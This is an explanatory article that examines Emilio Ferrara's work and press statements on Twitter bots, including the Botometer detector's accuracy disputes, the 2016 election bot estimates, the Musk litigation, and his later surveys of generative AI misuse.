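# Emilio Ferrara's public commentary on bots and AI disinformation

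## What social bots are and how Ferrara counts them

Emilio Ferrara is a professor of computer science and communication at the University of Southern California (USC). He studies automated accounts, influence operations and misinformation on social media. Reporters have sought his comments on these subjects since 2016 and, more recently, on generative AI. He joined USC's engineering school in 2015 and its communication school in 2020, according to USC Annenberg's interview *Emilio Ferrara fuses communications with computer science to track down social media manipulators*. He also leads a research team at USC's Information Sciences Institute, whose profile, *Emilio Ferrara*, lists the defence research agency DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research as backers of his work. He directs USC's HUMANS Lab, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor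 page, *Emilio Ferrara*. He previously worked at Indiana University's Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research. He told USC Annenberg that he came to the subject through modelling criminal networks, specifically the Sicilian Mafia, and found that the same methods worked on malicious online accounts.

Much of what Ferrara has told the press about bots is based on counts of them. The early counts came from a program that he and his Indiana colleagues released in 2014, so their reliability depends a good deal on how that program works.

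A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or partly. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) defined it slightly more narrowly in *The Rise of Social Bots*, as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Their definition included many harmless bots, such as news feeds and automatic customer service. Their harmful examples included bots that faked support for political candidates and bots that manufactured chatter about Cynk, a tech company whose share price rose 200-fold after trading algorithms treated the chatter as news. They wrote that "nobody knows exactly" how many social bots there were. They also called false positives the worst kind of error, since a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user.

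The definition of a social bot has loosened over the years. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) requires only that software control an account "in part". Under that definition, a politician's Twitter account that automatically copies their Facebook posts is arguably a bot, though it is plainly not one if a bot has to imitate a person. Some of the later dispute over false positives stems from this difference in definitions.

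### How the detector works

The program was released to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot and later renamed Botometer. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), a paper Ferrara co-wrote, describes the design. A user enters the name of a Twitter account, and the program fetches the account's recent tweets and recent tweets by others that mention it. It turns these into more than a thousand numbers, called features, none of which measures whether a tweet is true. Some features describe the account's profile, such as its age and language, and some describe its contacts, such as how many followers they have. Others describe the pattern of retweets and mentions around the account, the time between its tweets, the parts of speech it uses and the emotional tone of its wording.

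The program learns to recognize bots from examples: 15,000 accounts labelled as bots and 16,000 labelled as human. James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University had collected the bots some years before by running accounts that posted gibberish and recording which accounts followed them, reasoning that no human would want to. The learning method is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an account's features and classifies the account as bot or human. The account's score, between 0 and 1, reflects how many trees classify it as a bot.

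A score of 0.7 means only that the account resembles the bots in the training data more than an account with a score of 0.3 does. Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a 70% chance that the account is a bot, and the website later switched to a scale of 0 to 5 to discourage that mistake. The fourth version, from 2020, uses several forests, one for each type of bot, because fake followers and spammers have little in common, whereas human accounts tend to behave alike. *Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter that Ferrara co-wrote, explains that the forest with the highest bot score is the one most likely to have detected its own type of bot.

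Davis and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 for the program, which means that if one picks a bot and a human at random from the labelled accounts, the bot gets the higher score 95 times in 100. They added that this figure probably overstated the program's accuracy because the labelled examples were old. For *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues worked with four volunteers to label 3,000 active accounts by hand, and on these the AUC fell to 0.85. The old bots from the trap had scored around 0.9, but the newer ones clustered around 0.6, where the scores of humans and bots overlap. The hand labels were also uncertain, since two people looking at the same account agreed only 75% of the time. Retraining on old and new examples together raised the AUC to 0.94.

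### From a score to a percentage

To estimate what percentage of accounts are bots, a researcher has to pick a cut-off score and count every account above it as a bot. Varol and colleagues chose the cut-off that produced the fewest errors on labelled accounts, but they still misclassified 15% of the humans as bots and 11% of the bots as humans. The misclassified people included heavy retweeters, people who tweeted in several languages and people whose posts arrived through apps on other platforms. Accounts run by organisations were also hard to classify.

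Error rates of this size distort bot counts more than they seem to, because humans far outnumber bots. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 1,000,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of humans. It catches 47,500 of the 50,000 bots, but it also flags 47,500 of the 950,000 humans. Half the flags are wrong, and the measured share of bots is 9.5%, nearly double the true share. If the researcher raises the cut-off so that the detector catches only 60% of the bots but mislabels only 1% of the humans, also invented figures, it flags 30,000 bots and 9,500 humans. About a quarter of the flags are then wrong, and the measured share falls to just under 4%, below the true 5%.

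| Invented example (true share of bots: 5%) | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged, of 50,000 | 47,500 | 30,000 |
| Humans flagged, of 950,000 | 47,500 | 9,500 |
| Measured share of bots | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Flags that are wrong | 50% | 24% |

The accounts have not changed and neither has the detector, yet one cut-off gives a figure that is too high and the other a figure that is too low. In general:

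measured share = (true share × rate of catching bots) + (share of humans × rate of mislabelling humans)

Anyone who knows both rates can calculate the true share from the measured one. In the first case that is (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 5%. But the rates must hold for the accounts under study, and the only way to find out is to check a sample of them by hand. Varol and colleagues misclassified 15% of the humans in their sample as bots. If that rate had held across Twitter, they would have measured a bot share of 15% even if the platform had no bots. It probably did not hold, because their sample drew equally on every band of scores and so contained a higher proportion of hard cases than Twitter does. Still, the error is at least as large as the bot share they estimated, which was 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts.

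Yang and colleagues show the same effect with real data. They collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a cut-off of 0.7, the order reversed, because the cryptocurrency scores clustered around 0.6 while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label a batch of their own accounts before choosing a cut-off or, if they can't, to try several and check whether the finding holds.

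### The dispute over false positives

Many researchers who adopted Botometer did neither, and from about 2018 critics began testing it on accounts already known to be human or automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, scored members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament, openly declared bots and accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled every day for three months in 2019. They then weighted the sample so that 15% of it were bots and applied a seemingly strict cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used. Of the accounts above the cut-off, 41% were human, and the detector missed about 80% of the bots. With the German politicians as the human group, 76% of the accounts flagged as bots were human. Scores also changed over time. In the three months, 27% of the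 newly collected bots crossed the cut-off at least once, so a count made one week might not match a count made the next.

Botometer's makers answered that some of the German politicians might be using automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians who scored above the bot threshold and found one who was, a woman whose Facebook posts were also shared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. Botometer's makers also added bots from the critics' test to the training data for the fourth version, as *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) records. This very likely improved the detector, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that the new version performed better overall. However, those accounts can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

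Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went much further. They report that Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter above the usual cut-off of 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% a year later. They suspect that Botometer's makers had meanwhile added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Their main objection is that the best cut-off depends on how common bots are, so researchers who pick a cut-off have already assumed something about the number they are trying to measure. This is a valid criticism of raw counts, as the two columns of the invented example show, but it does not rule out a count corrected with a hand-checked sample.

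The German study with the 0.76 cut-off had found that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same cut-off and got 51.8%. Part of the increase may come from a change in Botometer between the two dates, as scores from different versions are usually not comparable. Gallwitz and Kreil also checked by hand, reading the tweets of every 2,500th account on their list of flagged followers, 109 in all. They found no social bots in this sample or the others they inspected, hundreds of accounts altogether. They went on to claim in an opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, that there is no evidence social bots exist at all, but a test of one detector on a few samples of Twitter accounts is not enough to support that claim.

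The complaint had reached the general press by then. The New York Times' *Who's a Bot?* (2020) quoted Kaiser calling the field's "gold standard" unreliable. A headline saying that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the coronavirus were likely bots had prompted the article. That figure came from Carnegie Mellon University, which used a different detector, and Ferrara had no part in it.

Ferrara and his co-authors reply to critics in *Botometer 101*. They grant that social bots have no objective, agreed definition, that the training labels are a proxy for a ground truth nobody has, and that Botometer performs poorly on inactive accounts. But they write that some critics pick small groups of accounts with high error rates to discredit a whole field, using "cherry-picking and strawman in disingenuous ways".

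A longer answer came from Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Its authors include two of Botometer's makers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, but not Ferrara. They object that public figures often have staff to run their accounts, so those accounts tell us little about ordinary users. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of shifting their labels, for instance by counting accounts as human even if they post news headlines automatically or cross-post through apps, which would make a detector built to find partial automation look worse than it is. The first objection answers the Congress test but doesn't apply to the 109 party followers. The second does apply to them, but it would have to hold for nearly every account on the list, and Gallwitz and Kreil say that the vast majority of the flagged accounts showed no automation at all.

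Cresci and colleagues concede that bot research has limits. Their list of six misconceptions includes the beliefs that bot detection is a solved problem, that one detector can catch every kind of bot, and that bots are mainly responsible for spreading disinformation, a point on which they find no scientific consensus. To rebut the sixth, that all bot research is useless, they cite cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots. These removals are decent evidence that detectors find some real bots, but little evidence that a given percentage is right. To check percentages, both camps give much the same advice, which is to review the flagged accounts by hand. Re-examining the old counts has become harder since Twitter, now X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023.

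### How reporters find him

USC promotes Ferrara to journalists. Its directory of experts lists him as someone who "can comment on election bots" (*Emilio Ferrara*). The university also publishes alerts that match its academics to news stories and give their contact details. This publicity helps to date his appearances and shows which subjects USC offered him on, but it does not show how influential he is.

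*The Bot Invasion*, a USC alert dated 29 January 2018, turns an upper limit on the share of Twitter accounts that are bots into an approximate figure. Its opening paragraph says that bots make up "as much as 15 percent" of accounts, but it later says that Ferrara's research "has shown that about 15 percent of Twitter is composed of bots". Varol and colleagues had given 15% as the top of a range that started at 9%, and only for accounts that tweeted in English about once a day or more. The alert also gives reporters Ferrara's email address and a quotation adapted from remarks he had already made to the news site TechCrunch.

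## 2016 to 2022: the warning that bots distort elections

Ferrara became a regular press source on bots through a study of the US presidential election, published on 7 November 2016, the day before the vote. In *Social Bots Distort the 2016 US Presidential Election Online Discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) estimated that about 400,000 bots had joined the election discussion on Twitter and posted nearly a fifth of the tweets.

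### The 2016 count

Bessi and Ferrara chose 23 search terms, among them #trump2016, #imwithher and several for the televised debates. They queried Twitter every ten seconds during three periods between 16 September and 21 October, collecting 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts. Twitter's limits on queries kept them from scoring that many accounts, so they ran the bot detector BotOrNot on the 50,000 that had tweeted most. These were 2% of the accounts but had posted about 60% of the tweets. BotOrNot scored 7,183 of them (14.4%) above 0.5, and those accounts had posted 18.5% of the group's tweets.

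They then applied both percentages to the whole dataset to get 400,000 bots and 3.8 million bot tweets. This is reasonable for tweets, since the scored accounts had posted most of them, but much less reliable for accounts. The other 2.7 million accounts had posted about three tweets each on average, and Bessi and Ferrara themselves list incessant posting among the signs of a bot. The scored accounts, which were the busiest 2%, should therefore contain a higher proportion of bots than the rest. Unless the detector missed a great many bots, 400,000 is probably too high, yet Bessi and Ferrara present it as a minimum. The press reported it as a plain count. In *Scrutiny over fake accounts turns from Facebook to Twitter*, Wells and McMillan (2017) told Wall Street Journal readers that there "were 400,000 bots sending political messages" during the election.

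Coverage also emphasized the bots' support for Donald Trump. Bessi and Ferrara could assign about 24,000 accounts to a candidate by their hashtags, and 76% of the bots among them backed Trump, as did 70% of the humans. Bots made up 10.9% of the accounts on Trump's side and 8.3% of those on Hillary Clinton's, a much smaller gap than the 76% figure suggests. The tweets differed more in tone, with Trump's bots posting almost nothing negative about him and the tweets from Clinton's bots more evenly split.

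### From the paper to the headlines

Ferrara (2016) wrote *Election Westworld?* for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The article was bolder than the paper in several places. He called the detector "95 percent accurate", but the 0.95 that he and his colleagues had reported was an AUC, not the share of accounts classified correctly. Varol and colleagues put that share at 86% on active accounts.

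He also wrote that most people can't tell bots from humans, reasoning that they retweet both at the same rate. But people can retweet a post because they agree with it, without considering who wrote it. Bessi and Ferrara also found that humans replied to other humans about ten times as often as to bots. That gap is partly explained by humans being far more numerous, but it hardly suggests that people were oblivious to the difference. Ferrara himself told Motherboard that people were "getting pretty good" at not replying to bots.

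The blog Informed Comment reprinted his article and stated in the headline that bots made up 20% of readers' Twitter news feeds. The study had measured what bots posted, but what each person saw depended on whom they followed.

Ferrara was more careful than the headlines about the outcome of the election. MIT Technology Review's *How the Bot-y Politic Influenced This Election* (2016) asked him whether he expected the bots to have an effect. His university was promoting the study at the same time, with a press release (USC, 2016) and a feature, Ballon's *Fake Tweets, Real Consequences* (2016). Within days, its engineering school, USC Viterbi (2016), had counted more than 40 news stories and posted some of their headlines, including the last three in this table.

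| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | Bots can "potentially alter public opinion and endanger the integrity" of the election |
| Ferrara to MIT Technology Review | "really hard or maybe even impossible" to interpret the influence on the outcome |
| Ferrara in The Conversation | Effect on the outcome "hard to quantify"; an effect on turnout in some places "plausible" |
| USC press release | Bots "are swaying the discourse" |
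| Ballon | Bots "could threaten the very integrity" of the election |
| The Sun | Fake tweets "could swing US Presidential election" |
| WIRED | "How Twitter bots played a role in electing Donald Trump" |
| Ars Technica | "How Twitter bots helped Donald Trump win the US presidential election" |

Nothing in the study supports the last two, because Bessi and Ferrara collected no data on how anyone voted. ABC News reported only what they had measured, writing that "a fifth of all US election tweets have come from bots".

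### Whether the accounts changed votes

Ferrara could consistently warn that bots might endanger the election while declining to say whether they had. But this left the warning with little evidence behind it, and he seems to have known that. *What's Going On* (2017), a USC Information Sciences Institute staff writer's account of a talk he gave to colleagues that March, paraphrases him as being clear that suggesting bots influence voting "requires a leap of faith". By then he had begun working with political scientists to find out whether they do.

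The best evidence came six years later and concerned Russian accounts, whether automated or not. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used survey answers from 1,496 US Twitter users at several points in 2016, along with the tweets that could have appeared in their feeds. They searched those feeds for posts by the Internet Research Agency, an organization with close links to the Russian government. They then compared each user's preference between Clinton and Trump in April with their vote in November.

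They found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changing one's vote. Their model put the effect at 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against to 0.78 points in favour. The upper end is about the size of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the study can't rule out an effect that would matter in a close state if every voter had been on Twitter. But only about 21% of US adults were, which would reduce the upper end to less than 0.2 points across the electorate. One of their measures also counted people who had preferred a candidate in April and then didn't vote, which is close to the turnout effect Ferrara had thought plausible. They found no meaningful relationship on that measure either.

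The pattern of exposure helps explain the result. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most people's feeds contained none, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

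Eady and colleagues stress that their data are observational and cover only Twitter. They leave open whether Russia's hacking had an effect and whether the public argument about interference damaged trust in elections. Their study also can't rule out an effect from bots that Russia didn't run, which may have been most of the accounts Bessi and Ferrara counted. Still, their findings make it less likely than the 2016 headlines implied that political tweets from disguised accounts had a large effect.

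### Who ran the bots

In November 2016 Ferrara told Motherboard that who was running the bots was "the million dollar question". He doubted that the campaigns were paying for them. His guess was either a third party with a stake in one candidate's success or a state trying to disrupt the election. In The Conversation he added that some operations might be based in southern states such as Georgia and Mississippi, because a disproportionate number of bot tweets carried locations there. Bessi and Ferrara had noted that sophisticated bots can fake their location.

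A US grand jury later indicted 13 Russians for, among other things, using social media to influence the campaign. *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, Ferrara's updated version of the Conversation article, opens with the indictment. Yet it keeps the line that the bots' controllers are "nearly impossible to identify", as well as the passage about the southern states.

USC was less cautious in *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists* (2020), which credits the 2016 study with revealing "what turned out to be foreign-operated bots, mostly Russian". USC Annenberg claims only that federal investigations into Russian interference later cited the research. Russia certainly ran accounts during the election, but USC offers no evidence that most of the accounts Bessi and Ferrara flagged were Russian. Many of the Russian accounts may not have been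 bots. In *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, a survey of the field, Ferrara (2022) uses the Internet Research Agency as his example of a "troll factory" and writes that people rather than software often run such accounts.

His work on the 2017 French presidential election came closer to tracing an operation. According to the survey, he studied 99,378 accounts that took part in MacronLeaks, a disinformation campaign against the candidate Emmanuel Macron, and classified 18,324 of them as bots. At least 800 of those had also been active in the US election discussion a few months earlier. He connects this reuse to a black market in accounts. The overlap is decent evidence that somebody was reusing accounts for political work, but it doesn't identify the customers. He checked only the detector's top 15 bots, and counted 13 as correct because Twitter had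 restricted or suspended nine and four more had been deleted. This check reveals little about the other 18,000 accounts, since it covered so few and took them all from the top of the list.

### The 9 to 15 percent estimate

In March 2017, Varol and colleagues published the best-known number in Ferrara's work, an estimate that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. They based it on scores for about 14 million accounts, each with at least 200 tweets.

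The range comes from using different training sets and is not a margin of error. A detector trained on recent accounts that the team had labelled by hand gave estimates of up to 15%. One trained only on the older, cruder bots from the trap gave 9%, and mixtures of the two sets gave figures in between. Varol and colleagues wrote that such estimates are "highly dependent on the definition and sophistication of the bots". They thought even 15% might be too low because very good bots could have fooled the people labelling accounts, and they gave less weight to false positives.

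USC Viterbi's *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* (2017) converted the estimate to "as many as 48 million" monthly users and reported that more than 60 news outlets ran the story within three days. Twitter then had roughly 320 million monthly users, and 48 million is 15% of that. Like USC's 2018 alert to reporters, the figure extends the top of the range to all of Twitter. Ferrara also leaned toward the top of the range, calling 10% conservative and 15% more realistic in his March talk, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute.

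### Bots that pass for people

Ferrara and his collaborators found even higher shares in later election studies. His 2022 survey lists a study of the 2017 Catalan independence referendum in which bots wrote 23.6% of the posts. A 2019 study of the 2018 US midterms classified 21.1% of the accounts as bots, and those accounts had posted 30.6% of the tweets. These percentages describe accounts arguing about politics during a campaign and can't be generalized to Twitter as a whole.

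Over the same years, Ferrara's public warning shifted from the number of bots to how well they copied people. He had already told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that some bots seemed to sleep, tweeted in bursts and then fell silent for an hour. "They clone the behavior of people," he said. His survey describes free tools that automate this by pausing an account's activity to match a human's daily rhythm.

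By October 2020, Ferrara (2020) was warning in *The data scientist keeping tabs on bots and the US election*, an interview with Nature, that fake accounts had become harder to detect. Mobile Magazine's *Bots could decide the outcome of the US election ... again* (2020) quotes him from that interview as saying that bots in 2016 "used simple strategies that were easy to detect", and that now "We are not able to detect bots that use AI". The first remark is hard to reconcile with his statements in 2016 that bots were using artificial intelligence to chat and were "incredibly difficult" for a person to spot, though he may have meant that software could still catch them. If the second remark is right, detector counts cannot show how common such bots were in 2020, and his own studies that year could measure only the more recognizable kinds. Neither quotation supports Mobile Magazine's headline,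 whose "again" assumes that bots decided the 2016 election.

In 2020 his group studied that year's presidential election and COVID-19. *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a review he co-wrote, covers both subjects. The election study appeared six days before the vote and covered more than 240 million tweets, most of them posted between June and September. USC led its press release with the finding that right-leaning bots outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4 to 1. The ratio among humans in the same data was 2 to 1, so part of the imbalance reflects who was tweeting about the election, as it did in 2016.

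The release also reports that about 13% of the users sharing conspiracy narratives, such as QAnon, were suspected bots. Bots almost exclusively retweeted posts by humans, and many humans then retweeted the bots they agreed with. Ferrara said the most important finding was that bots "exacerbate the consumption of content within the same political chamber". This claim about amplification is narrower than his 2016 warning and easier to defend, though a study of retweets can't establish what people would have read without the bots.

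He also said that manipulation in 2020 was "no better than it was in 2016", but the published figures show a smaller share of tweets coming from bots in 2020. USC attributes "a few million" of the 240 million tweets to bots, which is a few percent at most, compared with nearly 19% in 2016. The two studies collected and scored accounts differently, so the decline may not be real, but the figures don't support his claim.

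The right did not have more bots on every subject. Ferrara and a colleague published a study of the COVID-19 discussion in 2022, in which liberal bots accounted for up to 20% of all retweets and conservative bots for about 4.5%.

### Twitter v. Musk

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, then tried to withdraw, accusing the company of understating its fake and spam accounts. Twitter put these at fewer than 5% of its daily users and sued to force him to complete the purchase. CBS News' *As Twitter's new owner, Musk gets his chance to defeat bots*, an Associated Press story, confirms that Musk hired Ferrara that summer to investigate the problem and planned to call him as an expert witness. Ferrara told the reporter that he had no real interest in whether Musk owned Twitter and hoped only that his findings would help improve it.

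Ferrara never testified. Two weeks before the trial was due to start on 17 October, Musk said he would buy Twitter after all. On 6 October the judge, McCormick (2022), paused the case until 28 October so that the sale could close. It closed on 27 October, and both sides then agreed to drop their claims, according to NDTV's *Twitter-Elon Musk Litigants Ask Court To Dismiss Trial As Deal Completes* (2022). Ferrara's analysis, about 350 pages including supporting documents, stayed in confidential court filings.

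Others involved in the case have disclosed a little. CounterAction, a firm that worked with Ferrara, told the Associated Press it had found that at least 10%, and possibly 14.2%, of the accounts Twitter could show ads to were spam. On the other side, Analysis Group's *Twitter v. Elon Musk, et al* records that Christopher Bail of Duke University critiqued the bot counts of Musk's expert, whom it does not name. Filippo Menczer, Ferrara's former colleague at Indiana and a consultant to Twitter that year, guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

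Some of the disagreement was about what to count. Twitter's figure was a share of its "monetizable daily active usage", which Ferrara called "literally a metric they invented". That total includes people who open the app only to read, whereas the 2017 estimate left them out. If most of these readers are human, bots could make up 5% of Twitter's total and also over 9% of frequent tweeters. CounterAction's figure is the more direct challenge to Twitter, since it concerned the accounts that matter to advertisers. In a 2022 article carried by Nieman Lab, members of the team behind the 2017 estimate wrote that estimating the percentage of bots had become very difficult and that arguing over its accuracy "might be missing the point".

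The dispute over the number of bots continued after Musk bought Twitter. In March 2026 a jury in a separate suit by Twitter's shareholders found that he had broken a securities rule against misleading statements that push down a share price. According to DW, he had testified that Twitter's leaders lied about the number of bots. The verdict did not settle how many there were.

Ferrara published his own estimate in a survey in November 2022, the month after the sale. He concludes that spam or bot accounts make up about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, plus or minus 2%, and calls the evidence "reliable and robust". He does not explain how he arrived at 12.5%. Four of the studies he lists give a share of accounts, and the simple average of those shares is about 16%. Three are the election studies from the US and France, and the fourth is the 2017 estimate for active English-language accounts, so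 none covers all of Twitter. He also credits the midterm study with an accuracy or confidence of 99.4%. But according to the passage he quotes from it, Twitter had suspended 99.4% of the accounts that had no bot score, a figure that does not measure how often the detector was right.

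## 2023 and 2024: generative AI as a tool for misuse

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ferrara widened his focus from automated accounts to what people could do with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The bots he had studied in 2020 mostly retweeted what people had written, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a new post for every account and reply when someone answers.

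### Bots that write their own posts

In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023; posted to a preprint server in October 2026), a viewpoint paper for the journal First Monday, Ferrara considered how generative AI would affect bot detection. Early bots followed keyword rules or recombined existing text, and their repetitiveness made them easier to detect. Bots that use language models can respond to the conversation around them and rarely need to repeat themselves, so detectors that rely on wording, as Botometer partly did, would be less effective.

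His evidence for this was indirect, and he ran no test of his own. He cited a 2019 study in which even experts struggled to tell human writing from the output of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of ChatGPT. He added that later models had "presumably" narrowed the gap, which was a safe guess.

He suggested that detectors should pay more attention to how accounts behave together. Accounts run by one operator may share the same links or act at the same time, across several platforms, and those patterns remain even if every post reads naturally. He also proposed training detectors on generative agents, which are simulated people. Each agent is a language model that keeps a written record of its experiences, condenses the record into general reflections, and consults both before acting. The researcher knows which accounts are simulated, so nobody has to label them by hand. However, a detector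 trained this way learns to recognize the simulations, and real operators may behave differently. Botometer had a similar problem when its training data consisted of old bots caught in a trap.

Ferrara also warned again about false positives, saying that platforms could infringe people's free speech by suspending them in error. Better-written bots probably make such errors more common, because their detection scores are closer to those of humans.

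Yang and Menczer, of the Botometer team, later described a real case in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. In July 2024 US authorities seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for an "AI-enhanced" bot farm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). So Ferrara was right that operators would take up the new tools, though neither case shows how much difference the tools made to readers.

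### "GenAI Against Humanity"

Ferrara's fullest statement on AI risk is *GenAI Against Humanity* (2024), which he first released in October 2023. It sorts misuses of generative AI by four types of harm and by the intent of the person causing the harm.

| Type of harm | What it covers | One of Ferrara's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person | Identity theft, privacy breaches, defamation | Using a language model to harass someone from many accounts |
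| Financial and economic damage | Fraud, market manipulation | Inventing a quarterly report to mislead investors |
| Information manipulation | Misinformation and fake news | Running hundreds of Twitter accounts that push one agenda |
| Societal, socio-technical and infrastructural damage | Threats to democracy, social cohesion and technical systems | Writing a fake technical-support guide that gets people to install malware |

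The three intents are deception, propaganda and dishonesty. Deception means misleading people, as in a scam or an impersonation. Propaganda promotes an agenda, and dishonesty hides the truth for personal gain, as when a student hands in an AI-written essay. Combining the two dimensions gives a grid of twelve cells. Impersonating someone to steal their identity, for instance, is deception that harms a person. The grid is a useful checklist, though the distinction between deception and dishonesty is slight. Ferrara files fake product reviews under deception and fake research papers under dishonesty, and it would be easy to argue for the reverse.

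Most of his examples come from the news. In March 2019 fraudsters used a synthetic voice to impersonate the head of a German company and tricked the chief executive of its British subsidiary out of $243,000. In 2021 fake videos of Tom Cruise playing golf and falling over at home appeared online. Ferrara also cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, in which ChatGPT wrote content based on false narratives about 80% of the time it was asked to.

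These examples support different conclusions. The voice fraud is a real crime with a known loss. The Cruise videos were, as Ferrara says, relatively harmless, and they matter as a demonstration. The NewsGuard test measured what ChatGPT would write, not whether anyone would read or believe it. Two other examples hardly involve generative AI. JPMorgan Chase bought a college financial aid platform that supposedly had 4.25 million customers and found that only 300,000 were genuine. The platform had allegedly hired a data scientist to make up customers. Wells Fargo employees opened at least 3.5 million accounts using the details of existing customers, which required only access to records. Both cases suggest that people could already fake identities on a huge scale without a language model.

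The paper is a survey, and its data statement reads "No data was used in this work." Ferrara draws on published research and 14 news articles, and adds tables of "proof-of-concept" prompts for a language model, such as a request for a scam email that claims to be from a bank. This material is enough to establish that many kinds of abuse are possible, but not how often they happen or which of them do the most damage. Ferrara doesn't estimate either.

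He lists six defences: checking who is behind an account, authenticating content or requests, adding disclaimers to AI-generated material, labelling it as AI-generated, recording where content came from, and watermarking files with hidden signals that software can read.

Ferrara concedes that most of these would work only for "complying actors", people willing to follow the rules. A fraudster, for example, won't label a cloned voice. The objection applies less to records of origin, because a news agency can certify its genuine photographs whether or not forgers cooperate. But this helps only if the public learns to distrust pictures without a certificate, including many genuine ones.

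### People choose the harm

In nearly all of these cases, a person decides to do harm and AI makes it cheaper or more convincing. Ferrara notes that one website sells ready-made fake faces at $2.99 for one or $1,000 for a thousand. He is concerned about what happens when fakes become that cheap.

*GenAI Against Humanity* is about the risk of people misusing AI. Others in the debate about AI are concerned with systems that cause harm by pursuing aims nobody intended, and that might resist people's attempts to stop them. Despite its title, the paper does not discuss AI escaping human control. Even when Ferrara discusses the "most catastrophic consequences", the culprits are human, such as authoritarian regimes that censor their critics and "unscrupulous entities" that manipulate people in virtual worlds. He does not raise the subject of AI escaping control in his press statements about the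 2024 election either.

A few of his examples don't fit the grid because nobody intends harm. One is a poorly tuned model that repeats social prejudices. Another is AI-written books sold online, including mushroom-foraging guides, whose advice can endanger careless readers. Both are accidents with faulty products rather than a loss of control.

If generative AI is seen as a tool for misuse, the danger depends on what was holding people back before. Cheap AI should enable much more harm if the obstacle was the cost of making convincing fakes, but it may change little if the obstacle was the difficulty of finding an audience. The 2024 elections gave researchers a chance to find out which it was.

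### The 2024 election project

In June 2024 Ferrara applied the same approach to elections in *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He identified four threats: deepfakes, AI-powered botnets, misinformation tailored to particular groups, and synthetic identities with photographs and posting histories. Like its predecessor, the paper reviews other work.

Ferrara revised the paper after the vote. The fifth version, whose literature search runs to early 2025, has a section on "moral panic" that the first lacked. In it, he writes that the number of confirmed cases of election interference "remains limited" and that the alarm may partly reflect a habit of overestimating new technologies. He still thinks the potential scale and speed of AI-made content justify preparing for it. This fair assessment is the closest he has come to evaluating his own forecast.

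The other change makes the paper less accurate, because the introduction now says that "AI-generated botnets" played a significant role in 2016 in spreading misinformation and influencing public opinion. Ferrara presents this as an example of generative AI's impact and cites his own 2016 study among the sources, but that study counted ordinary bots and did not measure anyone's opinions. A table of past interference "enabled by AI or bots" has a similar problem, since the latest of its 13 cases is from Brazil in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The version he revised after the 2024 election still has no entry for 2024.

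The June paper was one of the first publications of the 2024 Election Integrity Initiative, which Ferrara leads with Luca Luceri, a research assistant professor in his lab. Lee (2024), in *The 2024 Election Integrity Initiative*, describes a core team of about a dozen researchers and as many student volunteers. The team planned to collect posts from TikTok, Telegram, Reddit and smaller sites such as Gab and Truth Social because, Ferrara said, studies of Twitter alone had given "a partial picture". Their first dataset covered 1.8 million TikTok videos about the election. They released technical memos without waiting for peer review, which can take a year or more. That makes sense when an election is months away, but it meant that Ferrara's memos on the dangers of generative AI came out before the team had measured how much of it was circulating.

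The team's best-known finding came in the last week of the campaign. Lee (2024) reports in *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that the team analysed 17.8 million tweets from May to July and linked accounts that shared the same web addresses, much as Ferrara had recommended in 2023. After checking the suspicious groups by hand, the team identified 34 coordinated accounts promoting Donald Trump and conservative narratives. Some had posted AI-generated images of Trump looking powerful and Joe Biden looking weak.

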